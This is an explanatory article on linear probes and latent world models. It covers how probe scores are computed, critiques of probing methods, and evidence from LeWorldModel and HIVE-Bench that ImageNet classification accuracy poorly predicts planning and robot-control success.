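# Linear probes and world models: when classification accuracy misleads about forecasting and planning

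## What is a linear probe, and what is a world model?

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train on a neural network's internal features without changing the network. If the probe can predict some property of the input from those features, such as the kind of animal in a photograph or the position of a robot's hand, then the features contain information about that property in an easily usable form. Researchers commonly use the probe's score on new data to measure how good a network's features are. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next if an agent takes a given action, and a robot can use one to test plans before it moves. World models also need good features, and their builders often report probe scores. Researchers disagree about how well those scores predict the quality of a model's forecasts and plans, and most of the relevant experiments date from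 2025 and 2026.

Linear probes and world models both start with an encoder, the part of a network that turns an observation, such as an image, into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) or a set of vectors. This output is called the representation, or latent, and is written z. It can be much smaller than the observation. The encoder in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reduces a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, roughly 150,000 numbers, to 192 numbers. An encoder is frozen if its weights stay fixed while a probe, a readout or a policy is trained on top of it.

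### Fitting a probe

Suppose a laboratory has an encoder and wants to know whether its latents separate dogs, cats and lorries. It freezes the encoder, runs it over a few thousand labelled photographs and stores each latent next to its label in a table. It then fits a linear classifier to most of the rows and measures how often the classifier correctly labels the rest. This held-out accuracy is the probe score.

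The usual classifier is multinomial logistic regression, which computes

softmax(Wz + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per class, b is a list of offsets, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting means choosing W and b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The procedure has changed little since. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), a study of training losses for image encoders, fits its probes on 80% of the labelled training images, uses the other 20% to choose settings, reports accuracy on a separate test set and averages five probe runs for each encoder.

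If the target is a quantity such as a position in centimetres, a regression takes the classifier's place. Ridge regression is the common choice: ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large weights. Its score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

If a block's position has a variance of 100 and the probe's squared errors average 10, R² is 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean on held-out data scores below 0. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) fits ridge probes to frozen latents and reports R² on a fixed, held-out 20% of the data. Maes and colleagues report the mean squared error and Pearson's r instead. Pearson's r measures how closely predictions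 and true values follow a straight line, and it stays at 1 even if every prediction is off by the same amount, so their figures are not interchangeable with an R² from another paper.

A nonlinear probe replaces the linear map with a small neural network. Suppose a latent holds the sine and cosine of a block's angle. A linear probe can recover both, but it can't recover the angle itself over a full turn, because the angle is not a weighted sum of the two. A small network can compute it. Maes and colleagues run both kinds of probe to see whether a linear map is enough to recover the information in the latent or a nonlinear one is needed.

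### Where the practice came from

Alain and Bengio introduced the name "probe" for classifiers of this kind and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. They attached one to each layer of several image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into a thousand categories, the probe's error was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last, and it fell at nearly every block in between. The error fell because later layers made information about the picture easier for a linear classifier to use. They could not add information, since each layer computes its output from the layer before. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person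 could not interpret them quickly enough to escape the lion.

Language researchers had the same idea slightly earlier. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties, and treats the work on vision as a concurrent proposal.

Also in 2016, research on self-supervised learning, where a network trains on a task that needs no human labels, made probes a way to compare networks. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, trained a network to add colour to greyscale photographs. To test whether it had also learned about objects, they froze it and trained linear classifiers on its layers to recognise the ImageNet categories. They could then compare their network with others trained on different tasks, even though the training losses had no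 common scale. By 2020 this was routine. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) refers to the "widely used linear evaluation protocol" and says that test accuracy is "used as a proxy for representation quality". In the paper's headline result, the linear probe's first guess was right on 76.5% of ImageNet test images, matching a ResNet-50 trained on the labels from the start.

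Linear probes spread largely because they need far less computing than the main alternative, fine-tuning, which retrains the whole encoder for each new task and usually gives higher accuracy. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) notes that researchers often prefer linear probes for this reason, despite their lower accuracy. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, compared 66 models on 27 datasets, for a total of 1,782 evaluations. This was feasible because linear classifiers need little tuning and have standard implementations. The paper also gives a better reason to use them. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's features, so it can hide the faults of a poor encoder by repairing them, which a linear classifier is too weak to do.

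All of this history concerns class labels, which a linear probe can predict as long as the latents of each class fall on the right side of a boundary. The encoder can discard everything else about the scene, and some training methods encourage this. Chen and colleagues' encoder learns to give similar outputs for two random crops of the same photograph with randomly altered colours, which trains it to ignore where an object sits in the frame and what shade it has. A linear probe for a physical quantity works only if the latents vary in proportion to that quantity along some direction. In a video of a robot pushing a block, the block's position changes in almost every frame but the label "block" stays the same, so an encoder could do very well on the label and still be useless for the position.

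### LeWorldModel

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a shared code library for the field, describes a world model as an encoder and a predictor. The predictor takes the current latent and an action and returns the next latent. A separate planner or policy uses the world model to choose actions.

Many later experiments use LeWorldModel (LeWM), which came out in March 2026. It learns from recordings of images and actions, without rewards or task descriptions. The encoder is a small vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, a network that cuts the image into square patches and processes them together. The predictor is another transformer, with about 10 million parameters. It reads up to three recent latents together with the actions, and each of its steps covers a block of five actions in the environment. The model trains on a single graphics processor in a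 few hours, which must have helped its popularity.

LeWM is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that predicts the latent of the next image rather than its pixels. The first part of its training loss is the squared distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², where ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted latent and zₜ₊₁ is the latent of the actual next image. Because the encoder trains together with the predictor, training can lower this loss by making the latents easier to predict. If this were the only loss, the encoder could map every image to the same point, which would make prediction perfect but the latents useless. This failure is called collapse, and the term also covers the less extreme case in which different observations map to nearly the same latent.

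Two rival world models that appear in many of the same comparisons avoid collapse in other ways. DINO-WM freezes DINOv2, a large image encoder trained beforehand on more than 100 million images, and learns only the predictor. PLDM trains its encoder from scratch, as LeWM does, but with a seven-term loss whose weights are hard to balance. LeWM adds a single term, the sketched isotropic Gaussian regulariser (SIGReg):

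loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here Z is the batch of latents and λ, the weight on the regulariser, is 0.1 by default. SIGReg projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions. It uses the Epps–Pulley test statistic to measure how far the values in each direction depart from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then averages the results. The Cramér–Wold theorem implies that if the projections match this bell curve in every direction, the latents themselves follow the corresponding multidimensional Gaussian. Collapsed latents all project to the same value in any given direction, so they incur a large penalty.

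When Wang and colleagues removed the term, the R² of a linear probe for the simulator's state fell from 0.90 to −6.14 on a simulated block-pushing task, and the share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal fell from 49.3% to 2.0%, both after a single pass through the training data. So a linear probe does detect outright collapse. LeWM's planner also depends on distances in the latent space, and Wang and colleagues caution that SIGReg shapes the overall distribution of latents without guaranteeing that situations far apart in the world will be far apart in that space.

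### Planning with it

The agent receives its goal as an image. The encoder turns the goal image into a latent z_g and the current camera image into a starting latent. The planner then draws 300 random action sequences, each five prediction steps long, or 25 steps in the environment. For every sequence the predictor produces a rollout, a chain of predictions in which each predicted latent is the input to the next. No new image enters the chain, so an early error carries forward. The cost of a sequence depends only on where its rollout ends:

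cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the last predicted latent. A low cost means that the imagined end point lies close to the goal in the latent space. The planner needs no probe and no measurement in centimetres.

Three hundred random action sequences will rarely include a good plan, so the planner improves them with the cross-entropy method (CEM). It keeps the 30 best-scoring sequences, sets the mean and spread of its sampling distribution to match them, draws 300 new sequences and repeats, up to 30 times on the block-pushing task and 10 times on the others. The search can settle on a plan that is not the best. The agent then acts, takes a new image and plans again, a scheme known as model predictive control. Many such planners carry out only the first action or two before replanning, but Maes and colleagues run the entire 25-step plan. Their standard test allows 50 steps, enough for two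 plans per episode.

Papers on LeWM repeatedly use the same four simulated tasks. In PushT, an agent shown as a dot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position and orientation on a flat surface. In TwoRoom, a dot travels from one room to a point in another through the only door. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves in a plane until its joints match a target configuration. In Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube in three dimensions and places it at a target location. The table gives Wang and colleagues' success rules and the published success rates, in percent, that they collect for comparison.

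| Task | What counts as success | Random | PLDM | DINO-WM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | combined position error of agent and block under 20 units, block angle within 20° | 2 | 78 | 74 | 96 |
| TwoRoom | within 16 pixels of the target | 0 | 97 | 100 | 87 |
| Reacher | each joint within 0.05 radians | 10 | 78 | 79 | 86 |
| Cube | cube within 4 cm of the target | 48 | 65 | 86 | 74 |

The random baseline succeeds in almost half of the Cube episodes, so LeWM's 74% there is much less impressive than its 96% on PushT.

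### Comparing rankings

CEM uses costs only to sort the candidate plans, so it does not matter whether the best plan's cost is 0.1 or 10, as long as it is the lowest. Many of the later experiments therefore use Spearman's ρ, which measures the correlation between two rankings. It ranges from −1 (reversed) to +1 (identical) and is near 0 when neither ranking tends to rise or fall with the other.

Suppose plans A, B and C would actually leave a block 2, 5 and 9 cm from its target, and the planner gives them costs of 0.1, 0.9 and 40. The two orders agree, so ρ is 1, even though the costs are far from proportional to the distances. If the costs of A and B are swapped, ρ drops to 0.5, and if the costs run in the opposite order to the distances, ρ is −1. But ρ does not show where in the ranking the mistakes fall. Swapping the costs of B and C instead also gives 0.5, although the planner then still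 picks A, the best plan, whereas swapping those of A and B makes it pick B.

### From probe scores to plans

Much of the later evidence comes from experiments on LeWM or modified versions of it. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) replaces the step-by-step rollout with parallel predictions. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) is an independent reproduction on TwoRoom, and *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) uses LeWM as its primary model. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) keeps LeWM's encoder and predictor frozen, adds a readout of the final state and changes the planner. With these changes, average success over the four tasks rises from 77.5% to 94.8%.

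That change doesn't affect any probe score for LeWM's latents, because the encoder stays the same. A probe score therefore cannot determine the success rate by itself. A more modest claim worth testing is that, with the planner and training recipe held constant, an encoder with a higher probe score should support better forecasts and plans. LeWM's own results make this look doubtful in one case. On TwoRoom, it reaches the goal less often than PLDM, although linear probes recover the agent's position equally well from both. Does a higher probe score mean better forecasts and plans, and if only sometimes, when?

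## What does a high probe score show about a representation?

A high probe score shows that a probe of that type, trained on that data, can predict the chosen quantity from the latent. Researchers often draw further conclusions, such as that the encoder learned the quantity during training or that the rest of the network uses it. Most of the work on whether such conclusions hold comes from language research, where probes predict grammar instead of block positions, but the arguments mostly apply to images too.

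### How much of the work the probe does

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may pick up the answer from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the words around it. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags. They then built a control task by drawing a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and keeping it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. ELMo's training had nothing to do with these invented tags. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word from its vector and memorising the tag that goes with it. The gap between the two tasks is the probe's selectivity:

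selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was more accurate than the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so it used its extra capacity mostly to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this memorising with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, a common way to restrain an oversized network, did not help.

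Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its tag. They also put an untrained network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors, and the probe still reached 96.3%. What ELMo had learned about context therefore raised the probe's accuracy by less than a point.

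A probe's score on the control task depends on the encoder as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise, so selectivity also depends on both. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared the language model GPT-2 with a copy whose weights had been reset to random values. A small-network probe's accuracy on random tags was 69.6% on GPT-2 and 45.7% on the copy. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8%.

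They also tried prompting, which uses a learned prefix to make GPT-2 output the tag itself, without a separate probe. Prompting had the worst selectivity of the three methods. Yet on the reset copy it scored only 13.1% on the real tags, against 12.6% for always guessing the most common one, which suggests that it learned very little on its own. The two controls give different answers about which method is the most trustworthy, and the result on the reset copy seems the more direct evidence.

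Control tasks are also hard to transfer to world models. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them more broadly. Camera frames rarely repeat exactly, so a frame can't keep the same random label across appearances as a word can. Comparing against an untrained encoder is easier, and probes on untrained encoders can score surprisingly high.

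*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why a wide untrained network can score well on a linear probe. Given enough random nonlinear features of an input, a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth function of that input. In a simulation with two hidden coordinates, the R² of an untrained network approached 1 at a width of about 100. The gap between trained and untrained networks was larger for real encoders. On drawings of people and animals, linear probes recovered positions from DINOv3, a large pretrained image encoder, with an R² of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights scored 0.33 under the same fixed ridge penalty, which penalized the random features more, and 0.66 when the penalty was chosen by cross-validation.

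Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the features from the positions. Positions explained 18% of the variance in DINOv3's features and 2% in the untrained network's, so training had organised the features around position to some degree. A probe can ignore the other 82% of DINOv3's variance, but that variance affects a planner that measures distances over the whole latent. The largest DINOv3 model they tested had a higher probe R² than the smallest (0.914 compared with 0.855), but positions explained less of the variance in its features (16.9% compared with 25.7%).

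### Information and ease of extraction

Suppose linear probes recover a block's position from one encoder with an R² of 0.9 and from another with 0.6. It is tempting to say that the first latent contains more information about the position, but this may be false. In information theory, the mutual information I(Y; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality states that no function f can increase it:

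I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

An image always contains at least as much information about a block's position as the latent an encoder computes from it. If probes measured how much information a representation contains, no encoder could score higher than raw pixels.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, followed this argument to its end. A probe's cross-entropy on held-out data, call it C, gives a lower bound on the information in the latent:

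I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − C

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the latent. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so anyone who wants to know the amount of information should use the strongest probe available. On this view Hewitt and Liang's worry disappears, since a probe that has learned the task has simply found more of the information that was there.

The answer is then known in advance, because the language model BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences. In principle, one could reconstruct a sentence from its vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English rather than of BERT. But real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. BERT did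 better on parts of speech in five languages and slightly worse in six, although in theory it cannot do worse. They attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data, and conclude that future work should define and measure "ease of extraction".

An image encoder can map different images to the same latent, so the latent can hold less information than the image. A high probe score never means that the encoder added information.

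Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that fits what probes do. They first fix a family V of allowed predictors. H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve without seeing the latent, and H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest it can achieve with it. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

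If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the data can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It holds all the information in the original, but a reader who cannot break the code can use none of it until the message is decrypted. A good encoder similarly makes the information in pixels more usable.

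The definition also gives a linear probe's R² an exact meaning. Let V be the linear predictors that output a bell curve of variance ½ centred on their guess. The log loss of such a predictor is its squared error plus a constant. H_V(Y) is then the variance of Y plus that constant, H_V(Y|Z) is the mean squared error (MSE) of the best linear fit plus the same constant, and so

I_V(Z → Y) = Var(Y) − MSE = R² × Var(Y)

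If a block's position has a variance of 100 and a linear probe predicts it from a latent with an R² of 0.9, the latent has 90 units of usable information about the position. This measure can show that one latent has more information about position than another, but it only counts information that a linear regression can use. A predictor or planner uses the latent differently, so the comparison may not hold for it.

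Usable information assumes the best predictor in the family and ignores how many labelled examples it takes to find it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, bring in that cost. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the latents, only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% without any model. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch, because a label to which the probe gives probability p costs only −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. With K classes and a first batch of t labels, the total is

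t log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

A probe that learns the rule from a few examples gives a shorter total than one that learns it only at the end, even if their final accuracy is the same.

On ELMo's context-free word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe with two hidden layers scored higher on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real part-of-speech tags (93.7%). Description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length could also separate two world models whose latents both give an R² of 0.99 after 10,000 labelled frames, if one of them needs only 50 frames to reach that score.

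### Presence and use

A network may not use a property even when a probe can easily extract it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by deleting a property from BERT's vectors. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected the vectors to remove the directions the classifier relied on, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no linear classifier did meaningfully better than guessing the most common label, then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

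| Property deleted | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could tell where phrases start far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, yet deleting this information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much the deletion harmed word prediction (Spearman's ρ of about 0.09), though six properties are too few to settle much. The result applies only to the last step of the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

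The deletion method has a serious flaw: it can remove several hundred of the 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors, along with much unrelated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of them. Deleting grammatical relations such as "subject of" reduced word-prediction accuracy to 8.7%, but deleting an equal number of random directions reduced it to 4.7%. Two gentler methods, which remove one direction per class (41 in this case), reduced accuracy to 79.5% and 86.8%, while random deletion left it near 94%. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original figures implied.

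This flaw exaggerates damage, so it cannot explain why deleting information about phrase starts did no harm. A possible explanation is that the method removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and BERT might still use a nonlinear encoding of the same property.

There is also evidence that probes can find features a network does use. Belinkov's review describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted a language model's internal state in the direction that improved a probe's prediction of whether the subject was singular or plural. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can decode. For a world model, the corresponding experiment would test whether the rollouts or the plans get worse when the block's angle is deleted from the latent.

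### What a low linear score leaves open

A low score is weak evidence that the quantity is missing. Take the earlier example of a latent that stores a block's angle θ as its sine and cosine, each of which a linear probe recovers with an R² of 1. If all angles from −180° to 180° are equally common, the best linear probe for θ itself turns out to be 2 sin θ in radians, and it makes large errors:

| True angle | sin θ | Linear probe's output |
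|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.50 | 57° |
| 90° | 1.00 | 115° |
| 150° | 0.50 | 57° |
| 170° | 0.17 | 20° |

The probe cannot distinguish 30° from 150°. The covariance of θ and sin θ is 1 and the variance of sin θ is ½, so the probe explains a variance of 1² / ½ = 2. The total variance of θ is π²/3, or about 3.29, so the R² is 2/3.29, or about 0.61. Yet the two-argument arctangent recovers the angle from the latent without error. The same latent can therefore give an R² of 1 or 0.61, depending on how the experimenter represents the target.

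A linear probe can score zero even when the representation contains the information needed to compute the target. If a latent stores an agent's position to the left or right of a door as a signed number d, spread evenly around 0, it also determines the distance |d|. But the linear R² for |d| is 0, because positive and negative values cancel. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses Xu and colleagues' terms to describe such cases as having high total information but low usable information.

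*RigidBench* (2026), which tests how well video generators handle the physics of solid objects, found a similar case in a real network, the video model Wan. It fitted probes at 150 combinations of layer and noise level. The best linear probe predicted an object's velocity less accurately than guessing the mean, while the best small-network probe reached an R² of 0.28. A network can also store more quantities than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a linear probe can then fail even if the latent is a linear function of the quantities.

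### Controls for a probe result

A probe score, such as Belinkov's example of 87.8, can't be called high without something to compare it with. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to support, but relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted are feasible with good controls. For probes on world models, the minimum controls are an untrained encoder, shuffled labels, a train-test split by episode and a nonlinear probe.

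The untrained encoder should have the same architecture and receive the same input, so that only training differs. *RigidBench* keeps Wan's image compressor and resets the main network that follows it, which separates information already available in the compressed video from what the main network learned. The penalty needs separate tuning for each encoder because it substantially changed the untrained score in Kutluozen and colleagues' experiment.

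Shuffling the training labels breaks any link between latent and target, so a probe should do no better than chance on the real test labels. *RigidBench* found the expected R² of close to 0. A clearly higher value would point to a mistake in the experiment. This is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's control task, because labels shuffled frame by frame leave no fixed rule to memorise. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses shuffling to set a common scale. It trains one control probe per physical variable on shuffled targets, with the simulator's true state as input, and reports each world model's error as a percentage of the control's.

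The split between training and test data matters because neighbouring frames of a recording are nearly identical. If frames are split at random, many test frames have a near-copy in the training set, and a flexible probe can score well by finding the closest match. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* therefore keeps episodes whole, with 80% in the training set and the rest in the test set, and *RigidBench* likewise keeps all frames of a video in the same set.

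When a linear probe scores low, a nonlinear probe shows whether the representation lacks the information or encodes it nonlinearly. It also shows when a small difference between two linear scores is unimportant. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* compared two trained models on the same TwoRoom frames. Linear probes for the agent's position gave an R² of 0.9977 for one model and 0.9971 for the other. With a small network as the probe, both scored 0.9994. The paper recommends stating the probe protocol wherever probe scores are compared, including within a single project's logs.

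## How well does classification accuracy predict robot control?

A probe can work correctly and still measure information a robot doesn't need. In two comparisons from 2026, the best-known probe score for an image encoder, its accuracy on ImageNet's thousand categories, poorly predicted which encoders made robots succeed. Probes for physical quantities such as joint angles and object positions predicted success better, although none was a good predictor in every case.

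### What a class label leaves out

A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, specifying the centre of a mug to the nearest pixel takes 2 × log₂ 224, or 15.6 bits, and specifying its orientation to the nearest degree takes another log₂ 360, or 8.5 bits. A robot needs most of these 24 bits to pick up the mug, and the label "mug" supplies almost none of them.

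An encoder trained on labels can still hold more than 10 bits. Its latent usually has hundreds of numbers, which is plenty of room for the mug's position. But keeping the position doesn't lower the training loss, and discarding it can. A mug on the left of a table and a mug on the right have the same label, so a classifier trained only on the first will recognise the second more reliably if both have similar latents. Random cropping strengthens this effect, as it does in Chen and colleagues' method. Many training recipes also mirror pictures at random, which swaps left and right, but a robot with two arms has to tell them apart.

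Imagine two encoders. The first outputs a list of 1,000 numbers, with a one for the correct category and zeros everywhere else. The second outputs the same list followed by the object's position and angle. A linear probe for the category scores 100% on both, but only the second encoder's output is useful for grasping. An encoder can therefore be good at both classification and control, but we can't tell from its ImageNet accuracy whether it is good at control. By this argument, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and robots' success should be weak rather than strongly negative.

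### Segmentation can fall while classification rises

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, observed encoders losing spatial detail during training. They measured this with segmentation, the task of assigning a category to each small region of an image rather than to the whole image. Many encoders output a vector for each image patch, and a linear classifier can predict a category from each vector. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is calculated for each category by dividing the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the area that either covers, then averaging over categories. An encoder gets a low mIoU if its vectors indicate that an image contains a dog but not where the dog is.

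The study covered sixteen self-supervised methods and four segmentation datasets. With every method, segmentation accuracy peaked before the end of training and then declined. Dai and colleagues report that classification accuracy generally rose steadily over the same period, though they document this rise less thoroughly than the fall in segmentation. The decline also appeared when they retrained the encoder for segmentation instead of freezing it, so it isn't an artefact of the linear probe. When they trained and tested the method DINO on the COCO photographs, its final mIoU was still 4.0 points below its peak, so a mismatch between datasets doesn't explain the decline either.

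The size of the decline varies widely between methods. On the COCO-Stuff dataset, replacing the final version of MoCo v3 with an earlier one raised its mIoU from 15.1 to 30.9. The same change raised the score of I-JEPA, an image model from the same family as LeWM, from 34.0 to 39.6. The median gain across the sixteen methods was 0.7 points, and nine of them gained less than one point. The effect is consistent in direction but often too small to make much practical difference.

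Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to patch vectors collapsing into fewer dimensions in MoCo v3, and to patches from different categories becoming harder to separate in DINO. They also tested three published measures that other researchers had designed for classification and that estimate an encoder's quality without labels. Over the course of training, these measures correlated with segmentation performance at −0.02, −0.08 and −0.30 on average (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that ranges from −1 to 1, like Spearman's ρ). Using them to decide when to stop training would have worked no better than chance, and somewhat worse with the third.

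The developers of DINOv3 met the same problem on a larger scale. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, report that ImageNet accuracy kept improving over long training runs while segmentation got worse. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the network with an earlier version of itself from before the decline:

loss = ‖XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ‖²

Each row of X is the normalised vector of one patch in the current network, and X₀ holds the vectors from the earlier version. XXᵀ is a table of the similarities between every pair of patches. This loss lets the patch vectors change as long as patches that used to resemble each other still do. The loss restored much of the lost spatial quality even when training had already gone far past the peak.

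DINOv3 has high classification accuracy and segments images well. If segmentation captured the spatial detail that robots need, DINOv3 should be an excellent encoder for them.

### Twenty encoders and one policy

*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 pretrained encoders on 24 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Twelve tasks come from RoboCasa, where a humanoid with dexterous hands moves food and containers around a kitchen. The other twelve come from RoboTwin, where two arms with grippers hand over a block, open a laptop or lift a pot amid random clutter, lighting and textures. The robots see only through cameras on their own bodies. Both setups have a head camera, and RoboTwin adds one on each wrist.

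In the main comparison, every encoder stays frozen and feeds the same policy, a network that turns images directly into actions without predicting their consequences. The policy has roughly 140 million parameters and learns by imitation, from 1,000 demonstrations per task in RoboCasa and 500 in RoboTwin. It uses flow matching, which refines random numbers into a sequence of 16 actions over 10 or 15 steps. The robot carries out 12 or all 16 of them, then takes new images. One policy handles all twelve tasks in a suite, with a text instruction specifying the task, and Liang and colleagues tested it 150 times on each. The table gives closed-loop success for half of the encoders.

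| Encoder | What it learned from | RoboCasa (%) | RoboTwin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 3D reconstruction from several views | 35.4 | 50.0 |
| C-RADIOv4 | imitating three other vision models | 34.8 | 45.2 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 32.3 | 49.4 |
| DINOv3 | images without labels | 31.2 | 30.4 |
| SigLIP2 | captions, plus predicting hidden parts of images | 29.1 | 44.2 |
| VC-1 | first-person video and ImageNet pictures | 28.4 | 25.1 |
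| DepthVLM | text, images and distance measurements | 18.5 | 53.7 |
| SigLIP | captions | 13.7 | 28.4 |
| ViT | ImageNet category labels | 13.7 | 18.6 |
| CLIP | captions | 11.4 | 21.3 |

Differences of a few percentage points in success rate mean little, because Liang and colleagues trained each policy in the main comparison only once. When they trained four of the RoboCasa policies three times each, the order of the encoders stayed the same, but DINOv2's success rate ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%.

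The encoder trained on category labels is near the bottom of both columns, as expected from the argument about labels. CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match whole images with captions, do little better. SigLIP2 has the same size and architecture as SigLIP but also learned to predict hidden parts of images, which is hard to do without information about where things are. It succeeds more than twice as often as SigLIP on RoboCasa. This suggests that the added training task helps, but the comparison does not establish this because the training data also differ.

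Other researchers had measured ImageNet probe scores for nine of the encoders under a single protocol. The correlation between those scores and success was ρ = 0.07 on RoboCasa and 0.38 on RoboTwin. With nine encoders, ρ has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But ImageNet accuracy would have been little help in choosing among these nine.

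Other standard vision benchmarks were no better at predicting robot success. Liang and colleagues checked ten scores in all, and none had a statistically significant correlation with success on either suite. Segmentation accuracy on the ADE20k dataset correlated at 0.10 on RoboCasa and −0.02 on RoboTwin. Depth estimation on the KITTI driving dataset correlated at 0.00 on both. So testing labels for each region instead of the whole image isn't enough to predict control. A segmentation label gives the outline of a mug, but not its distance from the gripper or the direction of its handle.

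### One vector or many

An ImageNet probe usually uses a single vector for the whole image, often the average of the patch vectors. The policy in HIVE-Bench uses every patch vector separately. To measure how much this helps, Liang and colleagues replaced each view's patch vectors with their average and retrained the policy. On RoboCasa, DINOv2's success rate fell from 32.28% to 9.94% and DINOv3's from 31.22% to 6.44%. Success rates fell in 23 of the 24 combinations of encoder and task.

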